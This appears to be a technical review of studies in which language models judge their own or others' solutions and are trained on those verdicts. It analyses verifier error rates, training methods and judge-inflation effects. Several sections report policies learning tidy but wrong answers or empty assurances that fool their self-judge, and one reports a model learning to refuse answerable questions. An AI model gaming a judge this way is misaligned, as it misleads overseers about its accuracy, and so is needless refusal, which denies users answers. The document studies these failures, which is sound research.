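Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, solved competition mathematics problems from OlympiadBench and then judged their own solutions. Both worked without the long chains of reasoning that Qwen3 can produce. The oracle was an answer key, so a solution with the right final answer counted as correct even if its reasoning was flawed.

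### How the models checked their solutions

The check continues the conversation in which the model solved the problem, so the solution appears as the model's own earlier reply. The next message asks the model to act as a "skeptical but fair math verifier" and look for concrete errors, such as bad arithmetic or a misused theorem. An omitted case counts as an error only if the model can name the case and it changes the final answer. Missing rigour does not count, and the model should accept the solution when a suspected error is ambiguous.

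| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection accuracy | 95.8% | 97.4% |
| Rejection recall | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| Accepted solutions that were wrong | 46.3% | 44.4% |

These three rates determine the full table of outcomes. Let $\pi$ be the share of solutions that are wrong and $R$ the share that the model rejects. For the 4B model, counting the wrong solutions that it rejects and the wrong solutions that it accepts gives two equations:

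$$0.958\,R = 0.125\,\pi, \qquad 0.463\,(1-R) = 0.875\,\pi.$$

The solution is $\pi = 0.495$ and $R = 0.065$. Per 1,000 solutions, that means:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B accepts** | 502 | 433 | 935 |
| **Qwen3-4B rejects** | 3 | 62 | 65 |
| **Total** | 505 | 495 | 1,000 |

The 8B model rejected even fewer, about 42 per 1,000, of which 41 were wrong. It accepted 425 of its 466 wrong solutions.

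About half of the 4B model's solutions were wrong, so random rejections would have been right about 50 percent of the time. Its 95.8 percent accuracy therefore reflects real skill, unlike GPT-4's 97 percent on its own Mystery Blocksworld plans. The 4B model was more than 20 times as likely to reject a wrong solution as a correct one. The ratio was about 10 for Claude Opus 4.8 in Kong and colleagues' test on proofs. But the 4B model rejects so few solutions that discarding the rejected ones would raise the share correct only from 50.5 to 53.7 percent. Youden's index, $J$, is also low, at 0.12.

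If just a tenth of the solutions were wrong, only 72 percent of the same verifier's rejections would be correct, according to the formula for rejection accuracy given earlier.

The verdicts are yes or no, with no probability attached, so we can't use them to calculate calibration error or identify the confident rejections. The instruction to accept doubtful cases works like a threshold set at an unknown probability. The rates also have no confidence intervals, because the paper doesn't report how many solutions they are based on.

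Xu and colleagues ask the model to look for errors because finding one mistake should be easier than certifying a whole solution. But models can also report mistakes that don't exist. In *CHAMP* (2024), an earlier test on competition mathematics, models had to find the first wrong step in a solution, and GPT-4 reported a mistake in 190 of 270 solutions that had none. The instructions about when to accept a solution may therefore matter as much as the search for errors.

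### Training on rejections alone

Xu and colleagues' method, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization* (NOPO), makes rejected solutions less likely and never rewards accepted ones. With this verifier, rewarding accepted solutions would reinforce 433 wrong ones as well as 502 correct ones.

For a rejected solution $y$ to a problem $x$, NOPO compares the probability that the policy gives the solution, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, with the probability from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$:

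$$\Delta = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The loss for that solution comes from research on making models forget unwanted material, where it is called *negative preference optimization* (NPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta\Delta}\bigr).$$

Its slope with respect to $\log \pi_\theta$ is $2/(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta})$, which is 1 when the policy matches the starting model and shrinks towards 0 as the solution becomes less likely. Training therefore gradually stops lowering the probability of solutions that it has already made much less likely. At the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the slope halves once the solution is about 59,000 times less likely than at the start. For a solution of 1,000 tokens, a 1.1 percent drop in the probability of each token is enough to reach that point.

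Suppressing a solution moves probability to other outputs without determining which ones. If every attempt at a problem failed, the probability may simply move to new failures. NOPO therefore weights the loss by the share of the group that the verifier accepted. For a group of $G$ solutions with rewards $r_i$ of 1 or 0, of which $c$ are accepted, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NOPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{c}{G}\right)^{\gamma} \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i:\,r_i = 0} \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(x, y_i)\right],$$

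with $\gamma = 1$ by default. The experiments used groups of 16. If the verifier rejects 4 of them, each rejected solution has a weight of 0.75, for a total of 3. If it rejects 12, each has a weight of 0.25, and the total is again 3. A group with 16 rejections has no effect.

NOPO is initially very close to GRPO, the usual method, with the rewards for accepted solutions removed. If GRPO subtracted the group's mean reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation, a rejected solution would have an advantage of $-c/G$, which is the same size as NOPO's initial penalty.

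### OlympiadBench compared with exact checks

Xu and colleagues also trained on three programming benchmarks and a set of logic puzzles, where programs checked the solutions. For code, a few public unit tests could reject a solution. For the puzzles, a program checked the format and the allowed values but not the clues. Failing such a check proves a solution wrong, so rejection accuracy is 100 percent by design.

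Each score below is the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. The last two columns show averages over the four benchmarks with exact checks. EM-RL uses no verdicts and trains the model to be more certain of each token. W-Reinforce penalises rejected solutions at full weight and rewards accepted ones at a tenth of that weight.

| Training | OlympiadBench, 4B | OlympiadBench, 8B | Exact checks, 4B | Exact checks, 8B |
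|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 74.4 | 40.1 | 37.6 |
| EM-RL | 74.9 | 74.7 | 40.2 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 74.4 | 77.0 | 42.5 | 41.1 |
| W-Reinforce | 73.7 | 74.7 | 44.9 | 42.4 |
| NOPO | 75.3 | 76.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 |

With exact checks, NOPO beat GRPO by nearly 5 points for both models. With the self-verifier, it was 0.9 points ahead for the 4B model and 0.5 behind for the 8B model. On OlympiadBench, the 4B model did almost as well with EM-RL, which ignores the verifier. All of these scores come from the problems the models trained on, although training never used the answer key. Only the code experiments tested transfer to new problems.

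The paper attributes the weak mathematics results to the verifier's low recall, which leaves too few caught errors to learn from. This is plausible because the 4B model rejects only about one solution per group of 16 on average, and at least a third of the groups would contain no rejection and so produce no update. But recall doesn't predict the size of the gain on the other benchmarks. For the 4B model, the puzzle checker caught 35 percent of wrong solutions and NOPO beat GRPO by 5.0 points, while on the programming benchmark TACO the tests caught 88 percent and NOPO led by 3.6 points. OlympiadBench is also the only benchmark with a self-verifier and the only one in mathematics, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of recall.

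Rare rejections also make GRPO and NOPO more alike. If the verifier rejects one solution in a group of 16, GRPO assigns that solution an advantage of −3.87 and each of the 15 accepted solutions only +0.26. GRPO then acts mainly on the rejected solution, as NOPO does, which may be why neither method clearly outperformed the other.

Removing the group weight lowered the 8B model's score on all five benchmarks, by 1.2 points on OlympiadBench and by 1.8 to 4.4 points on the others. The OlympiadBench drop is odd. The weight is close to 1 when nearly every solution is accepted, so removing it should change little unless the rejections cluster in a few groups. The paper reports no repeated runs. If a change this minor can move the score by 1.2 points, the gaps between NOPO and GRPO on this benchmark may well be due to chance.

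The other ablations used only code. For the 4B model trained on TACO, setting $\gamma$ to 0.5, 1 or 2 gave scores of 19.3, 19.5 and 18.7, compared with 17.8 without the weight. The default of 1 was also best on three programming benchmarks that the model had not trained on.

Scoring by the best of 16 attempts favours NOPO, because penalising failures leaves the model's answers more varied than rewarding successes does. On the programming benchmark CodeContests, the 4B model solved 37.2 percent of problems at the first attempt after GRPO and 26.9 percent after NOPO. With 512 attempts, it solved 48.5 percent after GRPO and 67.0 percent after NOPO. The paper gives no single-attempt scores for OlympiadBench. Penalising failures can also make training unstable, with outputs growing more and more random, so the researchers kept the last version saved before this happened.

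### Stronger solvers and harder problems

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that accurate rejections are typical. In the study, 15 models judged their own and one another's solutions without reference answers, on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. For each problem, they judged four correct and four wrong solutions from each solver, where enough of each existed.

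In this study, as the previous section noted, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B had a rejection recall of 0.68 on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.17 on solutions from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared solvers only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the fall isn't simply a result of the solvers failing on different problems. Recall fell for nearly all the verifiers, including two reasoning models.

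The likely cause is that weak models make more obvious mistakes. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and got a probability of 1. The verifier rejected this solution. Stronger models contradict themselves less often, and their early mistakes, such as a missed case, lead to wrong solutions that are otherwise consistent.

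False rejections depended more on the problem. The rates cited earlier from Gupta and Joshi's survey were 49 percent for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent for the easiest. They appear to describe GPT-4o's verdicts across all three kinds of problem, not Qwen2.5-72B's.

Many of these false rejections happened because the verifier solved the problem itself and got it wrong. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags match again if Bob picks either of the two balls of the same colour among his six, so the probability is 1/3. GPT-4o also counted two working choices out of six, but gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected the correct solution. Another model reviewed GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems and classified 39.1 percent of them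 as containing a mistake of this kind.

On multiple-choice questions, this habit can make a verifier worse than chance. If there are three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct solution. Its answer matches a wrong solution about half the time, so it rejects only about half of the wrong solutions. $J$ is −0.5, and training on these verdicts would favour wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues use this argument to explain why verifiers did worse than chance on the hardest reasoning questions.

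### Why the false rejection rates differ

Both studies found low recall. Xu and colleagues' verifiers caught 12.5 and 8.8 percent of the errors, and Qwen2.5-72B caught 17 percent of Qwen3-32B's. The studies disagree about false rejections. The 4B model rejected only about 0.5 percent of its correct solutions to competition problems, while Zhou and colleagues' results suggest a rate that low only on easy problems.

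The share of wrong solutions can't explain this, because it was close to half in both studies and affects rejection accuracy rather than the false rejection rate. The mix of problems could explain some of it. If Xu and colleagues used solutions in the proportions the model produced them, most of the correct ones came from problems that the model could usually solve. Zhou and colleagues' sampling gave more weight to rare correct solutions to hard problems. But if the 4B model rejected 49 percent of its correct solutions to hard problems, correct solutions to hard problems could make up at most 1.1 percent of all its correct solutions, even if it rejected no correct solutions to other problems. That seems too few for a set of olympiad problems.

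The prompt is a better explanation. Xu and colleagues' prompt favoured acceptance in case of doubt, whereas Zhou and colleagues asked verifiers to identify any mistakes or inaccuracies and gave no rule for doubtful cases. Zhou and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for a step-by-step check and one that required the verifier to solve the problem first. The trends with difficulty and solver strength persisted, but neither of these prompts favoured acceptance in case of doubt.

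Other evidence shows that wording and decision rules can matter greatly. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B judged OlympiadBench solutions and had an F1 score of 50.6 when asked for a single yes or no, 65.4 when asked for the first bad step, and 40.1 when asked to judge every step. A second model's scores varied by only 5 points. The pessimistic rule that Huang and colleagues tested led smaller models to make many baseless rejections, and it is nearly the opposite of Xu and colleagues' instruction.

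A model may also reject fewer solutions when they are its own. If a verifier compares a solution with its own answer, a model checking itself will often repeat its earlier answer. It would then accept its correct solutions and most of its wrong ones, giving it a low false rejection rate and low recall. Zhou and colleagues' verifiers mostly judged other models' solutions. Their set of 15 included Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but their analysis by difficulty combines solutions from all the solvers, so it doesn't show how these two models judged their own.

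The choice of models alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because false rejections rose with difficulty in every model family that Zhou and colleagues tested. Running Xu and colleagues' prompt on the same solutions and breaking down false rejections by difficulty would show how much the prompt contributes, but neither paper does this.

### Rejection accuracy after training

Xu and colleagues measured the self-verifier's rejection accuracy only before training. The only verifier they measured again after training was the public tests on CodeContests, where rejection accuracy is 100 percent whatever the policy does. The tests' recall rose slightly after NOPO, from 91.3 to 92.4 percent, while more wrong programs passed them after GRPO.

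Training on a self-verifier's rejections could make them less accurate even if the training works as intended. Suppose it eliminates four fifths of the errors that the 4B model can catch, and the policy solves those problems correctly instead. Per 1,000 solutions, correct rejections would fall from 62 to about 12. If the 3 false rejections remain, rejection accuracy would drop to about 80 percent and recall to less than 3 percent. The policy would still get about 445 of 1,000 solutions wrong, nearly as many as before, and the verifier couldn't catch almost any of those errors.

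The verifier may change as well. The paper says that the policy and the verifier use the same underlying model, but not whether the verifier stays frozen while the policy trains. A frozen verifier would have to judge solutions that differ more and more from those it was tested on. If the verifier shares the policy's updated weights, training could change its verdicts, and the accuracy measured at the start might no longer apply.

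## Self-play against the model's own judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the scores it gave its own answers, so the policy and the judge were the same model and changed together. After three rounds, the model was better at following instructions and scoring answers, but not at mathematics or logical reasoning.

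In this kind of training, the reward doesn't show whether the judge has started accepting more wrong answers, because it rises either way. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) therefore adds an answer key withheld from both the policy and the judge. The paper is a single-author preprint from July, and this Zhou is not the Zhou of *Variation in Verification*.

### A hidden answer key

The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the main policy was Qwen3-4B. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored every answer from 0 to 1, accepting those that scored 0.5 or more. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question and trained the model with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Each run had two rounds. Zhou used the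 hidden key to grade the model on 1,319 separate test questions.

Zhou also deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by requiring it to return a structured record with its answer and a trace of its working, and by switching off Qwen3's long reasoning. The policy then solved only about a fifth of the problems, whereas Qwen3 models that could reason first solved 76 to 88 percent. It therefore made many mistakes on problems whose answers are easy to check.

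The judge accepted 72 percent of the answers before self-play and 94 percent afterwards, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 percent (averages over three runs). The gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy grew from 51 to 74 percentage points, so about two thirds of the final gap existed before any training. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90 percent and accuracy still did not change.

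The answers themselves must have changed, because the original judge also accepted more of the new mistakes. Zhou had a frozen copy of that judge score wrong answers from before and after self-play on a subset of 128 questions. It accepted 65 percent of the earlier ones and 89 percent of the later ones. The wrong answers it accepted had become shorter, and they looked tidy but contained bad arithmetic.

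### What happened to the rejections

Zhou doesn't report rejection accuracy, but we can estimate it. In one of the three runs, the judge's false acceptance rate rose from 65.1 to 90.6 percent, and its false rejection rate stayed at about 3.5 percent. Combining these rates with the average accuracy over all three runs gives approximate figures per 1,000 answers:

| | Before self-play | After self-play |
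|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted | 515 | 723 |
| Wrong, rejected | 276 | 75 |
| Correct, accepted | 201 | 195 |
| Correct, rejected | 8 | 7 |
| **Rejection accuracy** | 97% | 91% |
| **Rejection recall** | 35% | 9% |
| **Accepted answers that are correct** | 28% | 21% |

This was the mildest of the three runs. At the average pass rate of 93.8 percent, the judge would reject 62 answers per 1,000 after self-play, compared with 82 in the table.

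A developer who tracked only rejection accuracy would have seen it fall by six points and might well have left the system running. Rejection accuracy ignores the accepted answers, which now included the 201 wrong answers that the judge no longer caught. It also looks good here because even random rejections would have been right about 80 percent of the time.

Before self-play, the judge was about ten times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one. Afterwards, it was less than three times as likely. On a set where half the answers were wrong, this change would lower rejection accuracy from 91 to 73 percent. After self-play, an accepted answer was hardly more likely to be correct than any other answer ($J$ fell from 0.31 to 0.06).

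The table also suggests why training moved the policy in this direction. Before self-play, 72 percent of the accepted answers and 97 percent of the rejected ones were wrong, so most training pairs probably contained two wrong answers. Training on such a pair can teach the model only which kind of mistake the judge prefers.

The judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, but Zhou reports only verdicts at the 0.5 cut-off, so we can't tell whether the most confident rejections were correct more often than the rest.

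### How large the gap can get

Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $a$ the false acceptance rate and $f$ the false rejection rate. The judge's pass rate is $\pi a + (1-\pi)(1-f)$ and the accuracy is $1-\pi$, so

$$\text{gap} = \pi a - (1-\pi)f \le \pi.$$

False acceptances widen the gap and false rejections narrow it. The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, and then it equals the share of wrong answers.

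Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but in this form it holds for any judge, because a pass rate can't exceed 1. The version that Zhou tests uses the share of wrong answers before training. This adds a claim that could turn out to be false, namely that self-play does not lower accuracy. In the settings that Zhou tried, the gap stayed below the limit:

| Setting | Accuracy before | Limit on the gap | Gap after self-play | Wrong answers accepted after |
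|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 0.11 | −0.04 | not reported |

The large gap thus applies to policies that are usually wrong. With reasoning allowed, the gap was small because there were fewer wrong answers, even though the judge still accepted more than half of them.

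However, a high starting accuracy doesn't protect a long training run. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has had no instruction training, on GSM8K with reasoning allowed. The same model judged each answer, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost as fast as with an answer key.

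When training ran much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". A small gap became large because accuracy fell, a case that Zhou's version of the bound leaves out. Showing the judge the correct answer for 1 percent of the questions prevented most of the damage.

The early success is also hard to reconcile with Zhou's view that the policy's error rate determines how well self-judging works. On the 128-question subset, Zhou's Qwen3-4B started at 30 percent accuracy, about the same as Rentschler and Roberts's base model, but did not improve at all. The base model probably improved because it could gain a lot by learning to reason through a problem, which Zhou's policy was not allowed to do.

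### Whether the self-judge is the cause

Zhou ran a control that used the answer key instead of the judge to pick the preferred answer in each pair, and kept everything else the same. The gap moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 3 points, so preference training does not inflate the judge's pass rate by itself. Accuracy stayed flat under self-judging, but the small rise in the control shows that even a perfect judge would have improved this policy very little.

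The inflation does not always happen. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy was flat in all five. Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker effect, probably because, as judge, it initially accepted only 13 percent of its own wrong answers.

A judge that shares the policy's weights could also get worse as those weights change. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions, treating GPT-5's labels as correct. They corrupted the judge's labels until only 72 percent agreed with GPT-5's, then trained the model further with either a changing judge or a frozen one. After an identical first update, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points with the changing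 judge and by 0.1 with the frozen one. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between the two kinds of judge, but they had not corrupted any labels.

In the run without corrupted labels, the self-judge's agreement with GPT-5 rose from 84.8 to 91.1 percent over three rounds. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a sign of healthy training. But GPT-5's average rating of the answers also rose, from 89.9 to 92.2 percent, so a judge that approved every answer would have agreed with GPT-5 more often than the self-judge did, both before and after training. Like rejection accuracy, agreement depends heavily on how many answers are wrong.

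### Judges from other model families

If the policy had only learned the quirks of its own judge, a different model would still catch its mistakes. Zhou had several other models judge the 4B policy's answers from before and after self-play. The false rejection rates and rejection accuracies below are calculated from the published rates, using the same approximation as before.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Rejection accuracy |
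|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (itself) | 65% → 91% | 4% → 4% | 97% → 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 6% → 7% | 97% → 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 5% → 7% | 97% → 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 3% → 3% | 97% → 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 25% → 35% | 89% → 83% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 44% → 55% | 25% → 36% | 89% → 83% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after self-play, although only Qwen3-4B had taken part in the training. Llama was the most resistant, but it also rejected a third of the correct answers, and its rejections were barely more accurate than random rejections.

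Requiring all three families to agree added almost nothing to Llama's verdict alone. Zhou argues that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so a plausible enough wrong answer passes all of them, and also passes any rule that becomes more favourable as more judges accept. But all three judges accepted 581 wrong answers, only modestly more than the 497 or so expected if their verdicts had been independent, so the ensemble failed mainly because each judge accepted so many wrong answers.

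Training against the ensemble raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41 to 73 percent on the smaller test subset. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, accepted 85 percent of the wrong answers, up from 56 percent. Rentschler and Roberts also tried averaging the scores of four judges and saw the same late collapse as with one.

When the solver hasn't been trained against the judge, using a judge from a different model family does seem to help. Lu and colleagues compared models judging their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family, and solutions from other families. Resampling until the judge accepted a solution helped least when models judged their own solutions and most when they judged those from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but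 slightly fewer from other families. The more closely the solver's text resembled the judge's, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. In two Qwen families, training for reasoning made the models better at judging other families' solutions but reduced the gain from checking their own.

Some of this contrast may come from how Lu and colleagues averaged the results. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong solver's work, while its cross-family score averages over many weaker solvers, which have more room to improve and make more obvious mistakes. Comparing solvers of equal accuracy would show how much family matters.

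*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports more favorable results for self-verification, with models typically doing better as verifiers than as solvers, even on their own work. But its verifiers choose the best of several candidates, and a judge that ranks answers correctly can do this well while still accepting most of the wrong ones.

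The two sets of results are consistent if a judge from a different model family starts out better but loses that advantage during training. When Zhou trained a Qwen policy against a Llama judge, the gap reached 0.40, which is smaller than the 0.53 to 0.64 for Qwen models that judged themselves but still large.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to have the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only if the two match. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, calls this *commit-first judging*. Zhou tested it on answers the policy gave after self-play and compared it with a "recompute" prompt, which only told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain. The false acceptance rate was 71.9 percent with the recompute prompt and 1.2 percent with commit-first judging.

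The subset contained only about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2 percent means one false acceptance. The evidence is stronger for a stricter version, *blind solving*, which was measured on the full test set. The judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and a program accepts the policy's answer if the two match. This accepted about 1 percent of the wrong answers both before and after self-play.

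Commit-first judging works because a wrong answer now passes only if the judge makes exactly the same mistake. If the judge solves a share $s$ of the problems that the policy got wrong, and its answer doesn't depend on the policy's, then

$$a \le 1 - s.$$

The judge solved 93 percent of the problems, so the limit was about 7 percent. The actual rate was lower because the judge and the policy usually made different mistakes.

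Zhou concludes that the recompute judge must have let the answer it was judging influence its own solution, since 71.9 percent is far above the limit of 7 percent. This may well be right, but that limit applies only to a judge that solves 93 percent of the problems. The same 4B model solves about 21 percent when it can't reason at length, which would raise the limit to about 79 percent. Zhou caps the ordinary judge's output at 256 tokens and gives no separate caps for the recompute and commit-first prompts. In the Gemma runs, the blind solver had reasoning switched on and 2,048 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more room to reason, and a fair test would give every judge the same amount.

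Blind solving also worked as a training reward. In three runs with Qwen3-4B, the verifier accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. Accuracy again stayed about the same.

### Correct answers that the judge cannot reach

Commit-first judging rejects a correct answer whenever the judge's own answer is wrong, so its false rejection rate is the judge's error rate on the problems the policy solved. For Zhou's blind solver, this rate was about 3 percent, no worse than the ordinary judge's, and rejection accuracy works out to about 99 percent. In the training runs with this reward, the published figures imply false rejection rates of 5 to 9 percent, which is two or three correct answers per test.

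School arithmetic is a favourable case, since the judge could solve nearly everything. Suppose half of the policy's answers are wrong and the judge rejects all of them. If the judge solves 97 percent of the problems that the policy got right, 97 percent of its rejections are correct. If it solves only half of them, that figure drops to 67 percent. GPT-4o's mistake in the problem with the coloured balls led to the false rejection of a correct answer. If a policy became better than its judge, such rejections would become more and more frequent, and training would push the policy back towards the judge's mistakes.

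In Zhou's programming experiment, the effect of committing first depended on the judge's ability. The judges picked from 16 programs per problem, and Zhou measured the gap between the share of picked programs that the judge accepted and the share that passed hidden tests. Committing first narrowed this gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap widened from 0.59 to 0.64.

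Gozel found the same pattern with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, and a search kept the best-scoring ones over 12 rounds. On a task about merging intervals, the ordinary judge gave high scores to 90 of 96 programs that failed hidden tests in one run and 93 of 96 in another. Commit-first judging reduced both counts to zero. On a task about parsing durations, it raised the counts from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own program was wrong. In one run, the final programs passed exactly the same share of the hidden tests as the judge's program.

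Gozel suggests having the judge solve each task a few times beforehand to learn where commit-first judging is safe. This check correctly flagged the duration task, which Opus never solved. But Opus solved the interval task only once in three attempts, which would have counted against using the method there, even though it worked. The judge commits to one solution for the whole run, so a lucky first attempt can make the method look safer than it is. The study is small, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

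Neither paper measures what a policy learns from a commit-first judge's false rejections. These would cluster on the kinds of problem that the judge can't solve, and Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show that a few clustered rejections can teach a model to abstain on a whole kind of question. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 750 factual questions, which it could answer or say "I don't know", with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for abstaining. The model correctly named the capital of a former state 12 times, and an ordinary judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98 percent of the new questions about such capitals that it could answer correctly before.

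Yue and Vance then changed only those 12 verdicts by hand and took the rest from a more lenient judge. The model refused 5 percent of the questions about former capitals when they accepted all 12 answers and 90 percent when they rejected all 12. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers.

The judge was not confident that the answers it rejected were wrong. It gave one of them, Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic, a 0.96 probability of being correct, but the researchers had set the acceptance threshold at 0.98 so that the judge would accept only about a third of the answers. The model also still knew most of the capitals it refused to give. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94 percent of them right. A policy that could not abstain would have to change its answers instead, which could do more harm.

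## Majority vote as the verifier

Majority voting needs no separate judge, unlike blind solving, in which a judge attempts the problem itself instead of assessing an answer. The policy attempts each problem many times, and its most common final answer becomes the key. A program then accepts every solution whose final answer matches the key and rejects the rest.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *TTRL* to train models on test questions without the answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 solutions for the vote and trained on 32 of them. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent.

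Majority vote, like an answer key, doesn't suit proofs. It also assumes that each problem has one right answer. In the Countdown puzzle, (7 × 3) − 2 and 2 × 7 + 5 both make 19, but a vote over expressions would reject at least one of them. *MS-TTRL* (2026) studies problems with several solutions and notes that most later versions of the method still rely on how often an answer appears.

### Vote share as confidence

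The natural confidence score for an answer is its share of the votes. If this score is well calibrated, answers with 60 percent of the votes are right 60 percent of the time. The reward, however, is 1 for the most common answer, whether its share is 20 or 90 percent, and 0 for every other answer.

Small groups of attempts make confident rejections impossible to identify. With eight attempts, any answer that appears has at least 0.125 of the vote, so none can fall below a rejection threshold of 0.1.

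The average reward in a group is the vote share of the winning answer. Rewarding the model this way therefore trains it to be more confident, and a rising reward is not evidence that accuracy is rising.

### Wrong keys and mostly right rewards

At the start of the AIME run, only 37 percent of the majority-vote keys were correct, or about 11 of 30, but 92 percent of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. This is because a wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0 when it differs from a wrong key, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit."

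Suppose the policy makes ten attempts at a problem whose answer is 25. Three attempts give 40, one gives 25, and the other six each give a different wrong answer.

| Answer | Attempts | Verdict by vote | Advantage by vote | Advantage with the true key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (wrong) | 3 | accept | +1.53 | −0.33 |
| 25 (correct) | 1 | reject | −0.65 | +3.00 |
| Six others (wrong) | 6 | reject | −0.65 | −0.33 |

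Six of the seven rejections are right, for a rejection accuracy of 86 percent. But nine of the ten answers are wrong, so random rejections would have been right 90 percent of the time on average. The update makes the wrong answer, 40, more likely and the correct answer, 25, less likely. The six correct rejections don't prevent this, because 40 is the only answer that the update makes more likely.

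The verdicts are harmful here even though the vote shares could be well calibrated. Each of the seven rejected answers has a share of 0.1, so if the shares are calibrated, the expected number of correct answers among them is 0.7, and the actual number is 1.

When the majority answer to a question is right, every verdict based on it is also right, and Youden's index, $J$, is 1. Using a wrong majority answer as the key makes $J$ negative, as with Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, so the vote is harmful as a verifier on that question. Averaging over questions hides this difference.

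The 92 percent is also not far above what a verifier would score by giving every answer a reward of 0. The model answered only about 13 percent of the questions correctly in single attempts (sampled at a lower temperature than in training), so those rewards would have been right about 87 percent of the time.

A short formula shows how fragile such a figure is. When the key is wrong, the wrong rewards go to the solutions that match it (a share $v$) and to the correct solutions (a share $c$). If a share $L$ of the keys is right, the share of rewards that are right is

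$$R = 1 - (1-L)\,m,$$

where $m$ is the average of $v + c$ over the questions with wrong keys. With $L = 0.37$ and $R = 0.92$, $m$ is about 0.13. The rewards were mostly right because the model's wrong answers were scattered. If the model came to agree with itself on every question, $m$ would be 1 and $R$ would fall to 0.37 without a single key changing.

### How training changes the vote

Training does make the model agree with itself. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the effect for training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the best policy for that key gives it a probability $p'$, where

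$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ were 2 and each round of training reached this optimum, an answer with 30 percent of the votes would have 46 percent after one round, 63 percent after two and 87 percent after four, whether or not it was correct.

He and colleagues checked this on four mathematics problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 attempts per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7 and 15 percent to at least 98.5 percent within 50 steps.

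This turns underconfidence into overconfidence. At the start of the AIME run, the winning answer had an average vote share of 0.17, although 37 percent of the keys were right. When the votes are unanimous, the vote share is 1 and the calibration error equals the fraction of keys that are wrong. At some point in between, average confidence must match average accuracy, so a single calibration measurement during training can look good by coincidence.

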